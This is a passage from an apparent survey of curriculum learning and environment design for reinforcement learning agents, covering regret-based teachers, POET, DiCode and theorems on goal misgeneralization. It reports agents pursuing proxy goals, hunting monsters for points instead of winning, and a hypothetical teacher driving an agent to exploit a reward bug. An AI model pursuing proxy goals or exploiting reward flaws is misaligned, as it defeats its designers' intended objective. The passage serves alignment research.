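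Monette and colleagues proved that if the teacher learns faster than the student, training finds a policy that no small adjustment would noticeably improve against such a teacher. A larger change might improve it, so this guarantee is weaker than minimax regret. In the theory, every level also has a minimum probability, so no level in the set drops out of training. The result doesn't cover levels outside the set, and it requires an accurate measure of regret.

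The practical version differs from the theory, for instance by replacing low-scoring levels with new ones in most experiments. In ordinary mazes, where the researchers could calculate regret, it did much better than the other methods on the hardest solvable levels. In a more varied set of grid tasks, it beat earlier methods only when the teacher used learnability instead of regret. The convergence proof does not cover a teacher that uses learnability.

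Mead and colleagues worked on the estimate instead, and looked for evidence of regret within the student's failed attempts. Suppose the critic predicts a return of 0.2 at the start of a maze, 0.8 when the student stands at the locked door with the key, and 0.1 after it has wandered off again. If the environment has no randomness, another policy could repeat the same moves as far as the door and then act as the student usually does from there. Ignoring discounting, that policy would average 0.8, so the student's regret is at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. In general, for an attempt that passes through states s<sub>0</sub>, s<sub>1</sub>, … and earns rewards r<sub>0</sub>, r<sub>1</sub>, …,

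regret ≥ max<sub>t</sub> [ r<sub>0</sub> + γr<sub>1</sub> + … + γ<sup>t−1</sup>r<sub>t−1</sub> + γ<sup>t</sup>V(s<sub>t</sub>) ] − V(s<sub>0</sub>),

where V(s) is the student's true expected return from state s.

Their score, maximized negative advantage, averages estimates based on this idea over the whole attempt. It has to use the critic's predictions in place of the true values, and if those predictions are too high, impossible levels could get high scores. So the researchers set the score to zero for any level the student has never solved.

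They compared the three scores in ordinary mazes, in mazes with a key and a locked door, and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. They also tested DEGen, a new kind of teacher that builds each level while the student explores it. The table shows success rates on hand-designed test levels, averaged over eight training runs. All the key mazes in the test required the key.

| Teacher and score | Ordinary mazes | Key mazes | Sokoban |
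|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| Replay, positive value loss | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| Replay, maximum Monte Carlo | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| Replay, maximized negative advantage | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 87% | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL, maximized negative advantage | 91% | 90% | 21% |
| DEGen, maximized negative advantage | 96% | 93% | 49% |

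In the key mazes, changing only the score raised replay from 3% to 84%. With either of the older scores, replay did worse than domain randomization, although both methods drew on the same kind of random levels. Few random mazes require the key, and replay with the older scores evidently failed to select them. This is good evidence that a teacher meant to find a student's weaknesses can leave the student with a larger weakness than random training would. The weakness here is a missing skill, but a poor score could similarly filter out the levels that would correct a proxy goal.

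DEGen was most useful in larger mazes. Most level-building teachers finish the level before the student enters it and then receive a single reward, so it is hard for them to learn which wall or door mattered. DEGen fills in squares only as they come into the student's view, so it gets feedback on its choices throughout the episode. When the training mazes grew from 13 by 13 squares to 21 by 21, its students still solved 80% of the key mazes, compared with 43% for replay and 31% for ACCEL with the same score. Training took about four times as long.

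The new score isn't always better. In Sokoban, ACCEL reached 51% with maximum Monte Carlo but only 21% with maximized negative advantage. Mead and colleagues suggest that most random Sokoban levels are impossible and many of the rest are hard, so selecting for difficulty may leave out the easier levels a student needs first.

Maximized negative advantage might work better than the older scores on mazes with a misplaced lamp. If a student had learned to follow the lamp, its critic would predict success near the lamp, much as the critic in CoinRun predicted high returns at the end of the level. When the student reached the lamp and found a dead end, the critic's prediction would fall, and this drop would raise the maze's score. But if the student had never found that maze's exit, the rule for unsolved levels would set the score to zero.

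In a grid maze, a path-finding program can check whether the exit is reachable. The teacher can then use the score 1 − p, which is highest for a solvable maze where the student always goes to the lamp. Many tasks have no such check. Another agent's success would also prove that a level can be solved, but an antagonist trained on the same mazes might go to the lamp too, and the estimated regret would again be zero.

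## POET and environments that evolve with their agents

PAIRED trains two students on the same levels. Another method, POET, trains many agents, each in its own level, and regularly tries them in one another's levels. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) designed it to keep inventing and solving problems without working toward a final task.

### A population of courses and walkers

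Their agent is a simulated two-legged robot, and each level is an obstacle course that it crosses from left to right. The robot senses its joints and speed, and it scans the ground ahead with ten rangefinders. At each step it receives a reward proportional to the distance it moves forward, minus small penalties for tilting its body and using its motors. If it falls, it loses 100 points and the episode ends. The researchers call a course solved when the robot reaches the far end with a score of at least 230.

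A few numbers describe each course, such as the roughness of the ground and the range of gap widths and stump heights. POET starts with flat ground and one untrained agent, then repeats four operations:

1. Copy courses and alter them. Once an agent scores at least 200 on its course, POET can copy that course and change some of its numbers at random. The new course gets a copy of the old course's agent.
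2. Filter the new courses. POET keeps one only if the copied agent scores between 50 and 300 on it, so that it is neither too hard nor too easy. It admits the most novel of these first.
3. Train every agent on its own course.
4. Try every agent on every other course, both as it is and after one training step there. If a visitor outscores the resident agent, a copy of the visitor takes over the course.

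The novelty of a course with numbers e is its average distance from the five most similar courses admitted so far, e<sub>1</sub> to e<sub>5</sub>:

novelty(e) = (1/5) Σ<sub>j</sub> ‖e − e<sub>j</sub>‖.

When the population exceeds a limit, POET retires the oldest courses but still counts them when it measures novelty.

### Why the hardest courses needed a detour

Wang and colleagues trained new agents directly on courses that POET had solved, using five agents per course. The best scores were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on one with rough hillsides and 13.6 on one with tall stumps. The agents walked up to an obstacle they could not pass and stood still until time ran out.

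The penalty for falling explains this. Suppose that clearing a gap would earn 20 more points before the next obstacle. An attempt that succeeds with probability p gains 20p on average and loses 100(1 − p), so it raises the average score only if p is above about 83%. A robot that is just learning to jump does better by standing still.

The researchers also trained agents on a hand-designed sequence of courses leading to each target. Each agent began on flat ground, and every time it scored 200, some of the obstacles grew one step closer to their target size. The researchers graded each target by how many of three thresholds it met, for stump height, gap width and roughness of the ground. Agents trained this way often solved targets that met one threshold, but fell well short of solving those that met two or three.

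This comparison favours POET in two ways. Every target was a course that POET had already solved, and a designer can't direct POET towards a course of their own choosing. The hand-built path also got only as many training steps as POET had spent on the target's line of ancestors, although POET had been training agents on as many as 20 courses at once to find that line.

The evidence for transfers is stronger. POET solved courses that met all three thresholds in each of its three ordinary runs, but solved no such course in three runs without transfers. In one example, a robot learned to move along flat ground on its knees, and a copy of it inherited a course with small stumps. The copy often stumbled there, but learned to stand up and jump after several hundred rounds of training. POET then transferred it back to the flat course, where it went on to score 349. Without the transfer, the kneeling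 robot was still kneeling after 3,000 rounds of training on flat ground, and scored 309.

### Enhanced POET

The first version of POET could build only a few kinds of obstacle, and its novelty measure depended on the numbers that described them. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced both the method of building obstacles and the novelty measure. A small neural network now generates the terrain by turning each horizontal position into a height, and random additions to the network make the terrain more intricate over time.

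The new novelty measure compares courses by how they rank the agents. POET runs all current and retired agents on each course, caps very high and very low scores, and converts the results to ranks between −0.5 and 0.5. The distance between two courses is the distance between their lists of ranks. Suppose three robots have ranks of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 on flat ground, and the last one scores badly because it wastes energy by walking with one leg raised. If tall stumps reverse the order, the distance between the two courses is √2 (about 1.41). A hillier course that keeps the order is at distance 0 from the flat one, even if it looks very different.

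On the original kind of course, this measure took about 82% more training steps than the hand-designed one to produce the same variety and difficulty, but it works for any kind of level. The researchers also made transfers harder by requiring an agent from another level to beat the best of the current agent's last five scores, both before and after a training step. This reduced the training needed by about a fifth.

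The researchers measured progress by counting the new courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agents produced so far and that POET eventually solved. This count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds with the original version but was still rising at 60,000 with the enhanced version. Agents trained directly on hard courses from the last tenth of each run failed to solve them, as did agents trained on terrain that was gradually raised from flat to full height.

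### Many specialists instead of one generalist

POET is designed to build a growing collection of solved courses, whereas a regret-based teacher is designed to produce a single policy with no large failure anywhere. POET does not guarantee how well an agent performs away from its own course, and in both versions of POET the agents became specialists.

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* compares POET with ACCEL, the regret-based method that edits stored levels. ACCEL produced and solved courses of similar difficulty with less than 0.5% of POET's simulation steps, and it trained only one generalist robot. That robot solved 12% of new courses that met all three thresholds, compared with 1% and 2% for robots trained by two other teachers. But it did poorly on six courses reconstructed from POET's results, so POET's specialists probably coped better with the extreme courses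 they had trained on.

### Habits and goals

The reward formula is the same on every course, but a POET agent can still turn out differently from one trained on a fixed mix of courses. POET stores the random seed that places the obstacles, so each agent practises one exact layout at a time and can fit its stride to the spacing. Its gait is also partly shaped by earlier courses. The novelty measure influences which skills the population practises. The 2019 version favours unusual combinations of gaps and stumps, whether or not crossing them is a useful skill.

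These differences concern skills and habits. The kneeling robot had a bad habit of moving inefficiently, but it was still heading for the finish. On the stumps it tried to go forward and tripped. An agent with a wrong goal would have competently done something else, such as walking to a marker that used to stand at the finish.

POET's walking experiments could hardly have revealed a wrong goal of this kind, because the agents were rewarded for going right, which in CoinRun was only a proxy for reaching the coin. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) names goal misgeneralization as a risk of open-ended AI, but POET's walkers provide no evidence about it either way.

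In the mazes with lamps, POET could preserve a wrong goal in one pair of maze and agent and the right goal in another. If an agent that follows lamps has solved its maze, POET might copy that maze with the lamp moved over a dead end. The copied agent fails there, so the 2019 version discards the new maze before trying any other agent in it. If the new maze instead descends from one whose agent goes to the exit, POET keeps it, but the lamp-follower never has to train in it. The exit-seeker also doesn't replace the lamp-follower in the lamp-follower's original maze, because both do equally well there.

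Enhanced POET's novelty measure might reveal the difference between agents that seek the exit and agents that follow lamps. If the population contains both, a maze with a misplaced lamp counts as novel because it puts the exit-seekers at the top of the ranking and the lamp-followers at the bottom. If every agent follows lamps, the ranking can't reveal the difference.

### When transfer spreads the wrong skill

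The reward for walking matched the task well, but *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula* (Dharna, Hoover and colleagues, 2022) adapted POET to a game whose standard reward did not. The agent wins by picking up a key and carrying it to a door. The reward gives one point for the key, one for the door and one for each monster killed, so an agent can score more by hunting monsters than by winning. Agents in early experiments mostly hunted monsters, which is reward misspecification, as with the circling bicycle.

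Transfers can make the problem worse. An agent that kills two monsters outscores one that kills one, so it takes over that agent's level and continues hunting there, although it is no closer to winning. The researchers compared this reward with one based on reaching the goal quickly and staying alive. In levels with one door, agents solved 62% of the playable levels under the standard reward, and 90% and 83% in two runs under the new reward. In levels that could have several doors, they solved 13% and 8% in two runs under the standard reward and 29% in one run under the new reward. There were too few runs to reliably estimate the size of the difference, but agents did better under the new reward in both versions of the game. Transfers were also more common under the standard reward, so frequent transfers don't show that agents are improving at the intended task.

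Dharna and colleagues also changed the difficulty filter. They admitted a level if a randomly acting agent failed it but a planning program, which searches ahead through simulated moves, could win it. This filter doesn't depend on what the trained agents have learned, so it would admit a solvable maze with a misplaced lamp even if every agent in the population followed lamps.

Designers of such systems have only indirect control over the results. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes between the designer's ideal objective, the incentives that drive the search, and the incentives that the resulting agents act on. POET, which Clune and Lehman helped create, selects courses for novelty and moderate difficulty, but neither is what the designer ultimately wants. The paper suggests running a search for a while, splitting it into copies with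 different random seeds, and measuring how far the copies diverge. If the levels included some where different goals lead to different behavior, the same experiment could show how much an agent's goal depends on chance events in its curriculum.

### Levels written as code

POET changes its courses at random. More recent systems have a language model write the changes as program code. *Weights or Skills?* (2026) describes Eurekaverse, in which a language model proposes increasingly hard environments. A robot trained in them transferred its parkour skills to the real world. In *Octax* (2025), a language model writes complete small arcade games and corrects them using compiler error messages.

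Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) used this approach in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* to train a single agent for the survival game Craftax. Their method, DiCode, keeps a family tree of levels, much as POET does. It picks a level that the agent solves at least half the time and whose offspring, if any, are all still too hard. A language model reads a description of that level and the agent's recent success rates, then describes a new level and writes it as a program. The program can change the map, the agent's starting equipment and the rules of combat. One early level supplied ready-made workstations and extra equipment for making iron armour, and its successor removed much of that help.

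DiCode's agents reached an average return of 48.55 on new worlds in the ordinary game. The best alternative, the same kind of agent trained on ordinary random worlds without a teacher, reached 41.59. DiCode's agents made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best alternative, and defeated a gnome warrior in 15%, which the other agents essentially never did. The competing teachers were at a disadvantage because they could choose only among random terrains and could not change the rules or the starting equipment.

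In further experiments, the average return fell to 41.12, no better than having no teacher, when the language model received no information about the agent's performance or the parent level. The return was 42.82 when the model could set a level's goal but not change the world. Most of the benefit therefore came from reshaping the levels to suit the agent's current skill.

Another problem in DiCode was that agents collected Craftax's frequent small rewards, for things like eating and gathering, instead of doing what the new level was meant to teach. The teacher then received a low success rate, which did not distinguish a level that was too hard from one whose purpose the agent was ignoring. Mitsides and colleagues added a bonus for completing the level's goal, worth at least twice the agent's recent average return in the ordinary game.

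The bonus made the success rates informative again, but it also made the generated levels reward different things from the ordinary game. Together with the altered rules, this removes the guarantee that an optimal policy for the training levels is optimal for the ordinary game. Mitsides and colleagues limit the danger by telling the agent which achievements each level asks for and by spending 20% of training in the ordinary game. The higher returns there show that the method helped overall, but not whether an agent sometimes pursues an achievement because a generated level once gave a bonus for it. Offering the agent a choice between such an achievement and something worth more in the ordinary game would test this.

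## Fixed and adaptive training compared

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether adaptive selection makes goal misgeneralization more or less likely. They gave every agent a correct reward, trained some agents on a fixed mix of levels and others on levels that a teacher selected by regret, and checked which goal the agents pursued when the true goal and a proxy required different behavior. They also proved two theorems that help explain the results.

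The main example is a mouse in a maze. The mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and in most training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner. Going to that corner is therefore a proxy goal that nearly always earns the reward in training.

### From few distinguishing levels to many

The theorems require a measure of how much return on the true goal an agent loses by pursuing a proxy goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best achievable return on the true goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. When C is 0, every level belongs to one class or the other. When C is larger, some levels belong to neither, because pursuing the proxy goal there can lose some return on the true goal, but never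 more than C.

The word "some" matters in this definition because policies that pursue the proxy goal perfectly can earn different rewards. Suppose the cheese is in the middle of the maze and the proxy goal counts only the first visit to the corner. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there earns nothing, while one that goes to the corner and then fetches the cheese earns its reward a little late. Training in this maze therefore discourages the first behavior much more than the second. If walls cut the cheese off completely, the maze is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese lies, because every policy earns zero.

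Goal misgeneralization is a particular risk when distinguishing levels are rare in training but common in deployment. Let α be their share of the training distribution and β their larger share in deployment. The worst case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

### Why a good average leaves room for the wrong goal

Training rarely finds the best possible policy, so the theorems assume it can stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if returns run from 0 to 1 and α is no larger than ε, at least one of these policies pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and has an average return there more than βC below the best possible.

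The proof constructs the policy. In every level it does something optimal for the proxy goal, and in distinguishing levels it picks a way of doing so that costs more than C. It loses nothing in the other levels, where pursuing the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. In a distinguishing level it loses at most 1, because returns run from 0 to 1. Its shortfalls are therefore

training: α × (average loss in distinguishing levels) ≤ α ≤ ε

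deployment: β × (average loss in distinguishing levels) > βC.

Suppose a mouse that always goes to the corner and stays there earns 1 when the cheese is in the corner and 0 when it is elsewhere, ignoring discounting, while the best policy always earns 1. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of the training mazes, the mouse averages 0.99, which is 0.01 below the best policy and within a tolerance of 0.02. If the cheese is elsewhere in 95% of the deployment mazes, the mouse averages 0.05.

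When α is larger than ε, a mouse that ignores the cheese every time exceeds the tolerance, but unless its policy is exactly optimal, it can still fail in some of the distinguishing mazes. With α at 10% and ε at 0.02, it could fail completely in a fifth of them, such as all those with the cheese in one part of the maze.

The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, not that it is likely. Many other policies within the tolerance go to the cheese. The policy that training finds depends on inductive bias, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately left out of the mathematics.

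### Why a small worst-case regret rules it out

The other theorem replaces average return with a policy's largest regret in any level. If that regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, the policy's average return in deployment is within ε of the best. This holds for every α and β and for every proxy goal, so the designer doesn't need to know which proxy to worry about.

When the agent sees the whole level, a single policy can be optimal in every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, so its average regret over any mix of levels is also at most ε.

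The mouse that goes to the corner has a regret of 1 in any maze where it could have reached the cheese elsewhere, so a tolerance of 0.02 excludes this policy, however rare such mazes are. Conversely, if a policy stays within ε of the best under every possible mix of levels, its worst-case regret is at most ε, because one possible mix consists entirely of its worst level. A method that protects against every shift in the mix must therefore find a policy with low worst-case regret, whether or not it uses a teacher. A method that protects against only one expected shift need not.

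The two theorems use the same ε but require very different things of training. An average within 0.02 of the best permits total failure in 2% of levels, while a worst-case regret of 0.02 permits it in none. An algorithm that easily meets the first standard might still have a worst-case regret of 0.5, and the theorem on regret would guarantee only that deployment returns are within 0.5 of the best. Most of the difficulty is therefore in getting training close enough to the minimum, which the theorem does not show how to do.

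### What the guarantee depends on

When a teacher selects levels by regret, the reward has to be right even in rare levels, where designers are least likely to have checked it. Suppose a bug gives the mouse a reward of 5 for entering a certain kind of dead end, which appears in one maze in a thousand. A mouse that goes for the cheese earns 1 there, so its regret under the faulty reward is at least 4. Under domain randomization, ignoring the bug lowers its average reward by only about 0.004, and the mouse may never learn to exploit it. A teacher that selects by regret would keep choosing those mazes until the mouse learned to exploit the bug, much as a teacher that selects by learnability can amplify a faulty checker's errors.

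Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest treating the true goal as uncertain in rare levels. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which cites their work, addresses the related problem of a reward that only correlates with the intended one.

The teacher must also be able to find or build distinguishing levels. For cases where it can't, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to research on agents that recognize an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert what to do.

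The guarantee weakens in proportion to the teacher's error. If the agent is within ε of the best response to the teacher's levels, and the average regret on those levels is within δ of the highest possible, the deployment shortfall is at most ε + δ. If the teacher never chooses mazes with misplaced cheese, the mouse may have a regret of 1 in those mazes and 0 in the mazes the teacher chooses. Then δ is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. This is a serious possibility, because Rutherford and colleagues found that common estimates of regret do not track actual regret.

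Finally, the guarantee covers only levels in the space the theorem considers. The mix of those levels can change in any way in deployment, but if every level in the space has one piece of cheese, the guarantee does not cover a maze with two. If the agent cannot see the whole level, only a weaker guarantee applies.

Regret compares an agent with the best possible policy. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that this comparison cannot separate a disappointing result from a disastrous one, so even a valid bound on regret may not measure what a designer most fears. They first compare the agent's return with the return the designer would get by deploying no agent. They then measure how far an outcome falls below that baseline using the value of a world whose state is unrelated to human preferences. In the building game Minecraft, such a world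 might be a city replaced by random blocks.

If the best agent would improve on having no agent by 0.3, an agent with a regret of 0.02 still improves on having none by 0.28. If the best agent would add only 0.01, the same regret could make the result slightly worse than having no agent. A mouse that ignores the cheese earns 0, the same as an empty maze, so it misses a reward but does no harm. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, the agent that followed its partner from one penalty to the next did do harm, as measured by its own reward.

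### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three tasks set in mazes of 13 by 13 squares:

- **Cheese in the corner.** The mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese. In ordinary levels the cheese is in the top left corner, and in distinguishing levels it can be anywhere.
- **Cheese on a dish.** The cheese normally lies on a dish. In distinguishing levels the two are usually apart, and touching either one ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to the dish gets no second chance.
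- **Keys and chests.** The mouse earns 1 for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Ordinary levels have three keys and ten chests, so picking up every key is usually sensible. Distinguishing levels have ten keys and three chests, so a mouse that values keys for their own sake wastes time on detours.

They compared domain randomization with two regret-based teachers, robust replay and the level-editing method ACCEL. Each teacher used one of two regret estimates. The sampled estimate is the mouse's highest return so far in the level minus its current average return. Maximum Monte Carlo is similar but subtracts the critic's prediction instead of the average. The exact estimate replaces the highest return so far with the best achievable return, which a search program calculates. Few real tasks would allow this calculation, so the exact estimate stands in for a better teacher than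 anyone can usually build.

The share of distinguishing levels in the underlying mix ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with further runs at 0% and 100%. Training lasted 200 million steps, or 400 million for keys and chests. The researchers then tested the agents only on distinguishing levels.

| Task | Share domain randomization needed | Results with regret-based teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | All worked at 1%, and some at lower shares |
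| Cheese on a dish | About 1% | Most worked at lower shares |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | ACCEL worked at every share above zero with exact estimates, but did worse than domain randomization with sampled ones |

ACCEL with exact estimates performed best in all three tasks and remained robust even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. Replay with sampled estimates was the least robust regret-based method overall.

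To confirm that the failures were goal misgeneralization, the researchers checked two other scores. The agents did well in ordinary levels, so they could cross a maze. In the cheese tasks, agents with a low return in distinguishing levels scored high on reaching the corner or the dish, although training never rewarded that in itself.

The failures of domain randomization did not come from a shortage of examples. Each maze was played for 128 steps, so 200 million steps of training covered about 1.6 million mazes. At a share of 1%, roughly 16,000 of them had misplaced cheese, and the mouse still learned to go to the corner. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues had greatly reduced the failure with a share of 2%. The share a fixed mix needs evidently varies a good deal between tasks.

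As the theory predicts, the regret-based teachers chose distinguishing levels more often than these levels appeared in the underlying mix, except with the sampled estimates in keys and chests. But the share they chose fell as the levels became rarer, and when the levels were rare enough, most of the methods failed too. Replay can only reuse levels that random generation produces, while ACCEL can also make new ones from them. Its edits in the main experiments moved the walls and the mouse but left the cheese where it was, so one maze with misplaced cheese could produce many more.

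Good average results also hid some failures. The researchers took one trained mouse from each setting in the corner task and moved the cheese through 122 positions in the same maze. Mice trained with the better methods reached the cheese in more positions, but some mice had blind spots, positions where they failed to get it. So none of the methods should count as having reached the minimum worst-case regret.

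The regret-based agents used more simulation than domain randomization because, for each round of training, they also played about two rounds just to score levels. In the dish task with a share of 0.1%, domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing when training continued past 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps did not bring it up to what most of the regret-based methods had achieved in 200 million. That much extra training more than makes up for the difference in simulation, so the difference does not explain the gap at those shares, at least in this task.

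The benefit came from selecting levels by regret, not just from making training harder. The researchers also tried teachers that chose the levels with the lowest return. In most settings of the corner task, about 80% of the mazes these teachers stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly generated ordinary mazes. Mice trained by these teachers failed even in ordinary levels. No one had tested for goal misgeneralization with teachers that select by learnability, so how they would compare is unknown.

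### Levels that the training mix lacks

When the share was exactly zero, no level ever distinguished the proxy goal from the true one, so neither replay nor the main version of ACCEL could do anything about the proxy goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore compared four versions of ACCEL that differ only in how they edit a level. Each version makes 12 small edits in a row.

The version from the main experiments also never changes the number of keys and chests, so in every task it can copy a distinguishing level but can't create one from an ordinary level. A second version ends each series of edits by redrawing the cheese's position from the training mix. If only 1% of that mix has misplaced cheese, 99% of the copies of a useful maze end up with the cheese back in the corner, and the teacher loses most of what it found. This version did worse. A third version redrew the position only some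 of the time, leaving about 35% of the edited levels with their original classification, and its results fell between those of the other two.

The fourth version ends each series by placing the cheese at random, whatever the training mix contains. In keys and chests, it picks the scarce object at random, with equal odds. Even when the training mix had no distinguishing levels, this teacher filled its store with them under either regret estimate, and it could prevent goal misgeneralization.

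That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the difference at zero came mainly from the editor's freedom to move the cheese. A designer who has an editor that moves the cheese at random could use it to make the fixed mix, and domain randomization does well when all of its levels come from the distinguishing generator. Selection by regret should help more when a proxy fails only in an unusual combination of features, which random editing would produce occasionally but a fixed mix would contain too rarely to matter. The experiments did not include such a case.

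In another test, the researchers restricted misplaced cheese in training to a square region around the corner, then tested the mice with cheese anywhere in the maze. Mice trained with domain randomization earned low returns regardless of the region's size. The regret-based teachers chose more of the useful levels and in some cases prevented misgeneralization. The theorem does not guarantee this result when the region is smaller than the maze, because it does not cover cheese positions that the teacher could not use.

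### When adaptive selection did worse

The keys and chests task provides the clearest evidence that an adaptive teacher can make goal misgeneralization worse. With sampled estimates, ACCEL's agents did worse in distinguishing levels than agents trained on the fixed mix, and the teacher did not favour those levels. The average number of keys the agents carried followed the same pattern as the proxy scores in the other tasks. This suggests that they were hoarding keys, although the proxy is harder to define here than "go to the corner".

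The cause was probably that the sampled estimate of regret uses the highest return the mouse has reached so far in place of the best achievable return. In a level with ten keys and three chests, the mouse seldom opens many chests by luck, so its highest return stays low and the teacher underestimates its regret. The mouse bumps into chests much more often in an ordinary level.

Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the mouse can open three chests in either kind of level. In an ordinary level it averages 2.4 and has once opened all three, so the estimated regret is correctly 0.6. In a level with few chests it averages 0.8 and has never opened more than one, so the estimated regret is 0.2, although the true regret is 2.2. The teacher would choose the ordinary level, where going for every key does little harm.

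The same estimate misled replay less than it misled ACCEL. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's greater flexibility was a disadvantage because a teacher that can create more high-scoring levels also multiplies the effect of a flawed score. Mead and colleagues later found a similar reversal in mazes with locked doors, but there the agents lacked a skill, whereas in keys and chests the flawed score seems to have affected what the agents pursued.

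Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect minimax regret to become more useful as AI systems improve, because a more capable system should also be a better teacher, able to find rare levels where another system pursues the wrong goal. This would help because training that improves an agent's skills without correcting its goal can make its mistakes worse. But a more capable teacher helps only if its regret estimates improve along with its ability to search. ACCEL's flexibility made it the best method in the study when regret estimates were exact, but made things worse in keys and chests when the estimates were sampled.

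### How likely the wrong goal is

The experiments partly fill the gap left by the theorem on average return by showing how often training leads to the proxy in particular tasks. They also show how much this depends on task design. In the dish task, the mouse sees a stack of grids, each for one kind of object. The researchers had given the cheese one grid and the dish six identical ones, to make the dish easier to learn about. With a single dish grid, even domain randomization resisted the proxy fairly well at low shares. The extra grids made it much more vulnerable but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

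Abdel Sadek and colleagues built the tasks to bring out the problem, so the thresholds for domain randomization are not estimates of how common it is elsewhere. The comparison between methods is more informative, because the same bias applied to every method, and the teachers found distinguishing levels about as often regardless of how many grids showed the dish.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, offer a partial theory of which policy training finds. One of them, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, also worked on the regret experiments. They study an idealized learner that weighs a policy's average regret against its complexity. After n episodes, and leaving out smaller terms, it favours the policy with the lowest value of

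nG + λ log n,

where G is the policy's average regret and λ measures its complexity, roughly how precisely the network's parameters have to be set to produce it. The regret term grows faster than the complexity term. The learner therefore starts with simple policies that have high regret and moves in sudden steps to complex policies with lower regret.

This suggests why it is so dangerous for distinguishing levels to be rare. Suppose "go to the cheese" has a λ that is 10 higher than "go to the corner", and that going to the corner fails completely in distinguishing levels and only there. Its average regret is then α, and the learner switches to the cheese when nα exceeds 10 log n. That takes about 650 episodes when α is 10%, about 9,100 when it is 1%, and about 117,000 when it is 0.1%. The 10 is only illustrative, but for any value, making the levels ten times rarer delays the switch by somewhat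 more than a factor of ten. If the same reasoning holds when the mix of levels changes, a teacher that raises the share of distinguishing levels from 1% to 10% would bring the switch forward by the same factor.

Elliott and colleagues saw such steps in an ordinary neural network. Their agent also looked for cheese, which was in the top left corner in about a third of the episodes and in a random position in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability. It then headed for the top left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and only later went straight to the cheese. At each change, regret fell sharply and measured complexity rose. An agent can evidently go through a stage of heading for the corner even when the cheese is placed at random in most training episodes, and whether it leaves that stage depends on how long training continues.

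No one appears to have replicated the comparison between fixed and regret-based training, in these tasks or in larger ones. The main evidence therefore comes from one research group and three small mazes, where the agent can see the whole maze and a program can calculate the right answer. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers far more ways of training an agent, with over 100 training pipelines, each tested in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. It is about whether a designer who knows how an agent was trained can predict the goal it will pursue, and it focuses on the order of the training stages.

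## When the learner cannot see which task it faces

The mice in those experiments saw the whole maze, including the cheese. But many agents have to act without knowing some fact that determines which action is best. They can only act on how likely each possibility is, which they learn from training. A teacher that changes how often each possibility occurs can therefore teach them the wrong odds.

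Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this problem curriculum-induced covariate shift. Covariate shift is the standard term for a mismatch between the inputs a system receives in training and the ones it receives later, and here the curriculum causes that mismatch.

### Ice that the driver cannot see

The main example is a self-driving car on roads that are occasionally icy, where the ice is hard to spot in advance. A teacher has good reason to show the car icy roads often, because it needs practice on them. But a car trained this way may learn to expect ice everywhere and drive very slowly in fair weather.

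Suppose a car earns 10 for driving fast on a dry road and −50 for driving fast on ice, while driving slowly earns 6 on either. If a share q of roads is icy, driving fast earns 10 − 60q on average, which beats 6 as long as q is below about 6.7%. If 2% of real roads are icy, the car should drive fast and average 8.8. But if the teacher puts ice on 30% of the training roads, driving fast averages −8 in training. The car then learns to drive slowly, and on real roads it earns 6 instead of 8.8, even though the reward was correct and training included both kinds of road.

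In general, let h be everything the agent has seen and done so far in the episode, and let θ be the hidden fact. The value of continuing with policy π is

Σ<sub>θ</sub> P(θ | h) V(π; h, θ), where P(θ | h) is proportional to P(θ) × P(h | θ).

The teacher controls P(θ), the overall frequency of each possibility, and so changes the weights in this average.

Jiang and colleagues show that the shift is harmless if the agent's observations reveal the hidden fact and training includes every possibility that occurs in deployment. If the car can see the ice in time, P(ice | h) is 1 whether ice covers 2% of the training roads or 30%. This is why the earlier proof about start distributions required an agent that observes the full state, and why Jiang and colleagues exempt goal-conditioned agents, which receive the goal as an input. A small shift may not matter even when the fact stays hidden. For example,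 fast driving would still be the better choice if the share of icy roads rose from 2% to 5%.

*Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes a related difficulty that does not depend on hidden facts. A student's experience already changes as its policy changes, and an adaptive curriculum also changes the levels.

### Apple or banana

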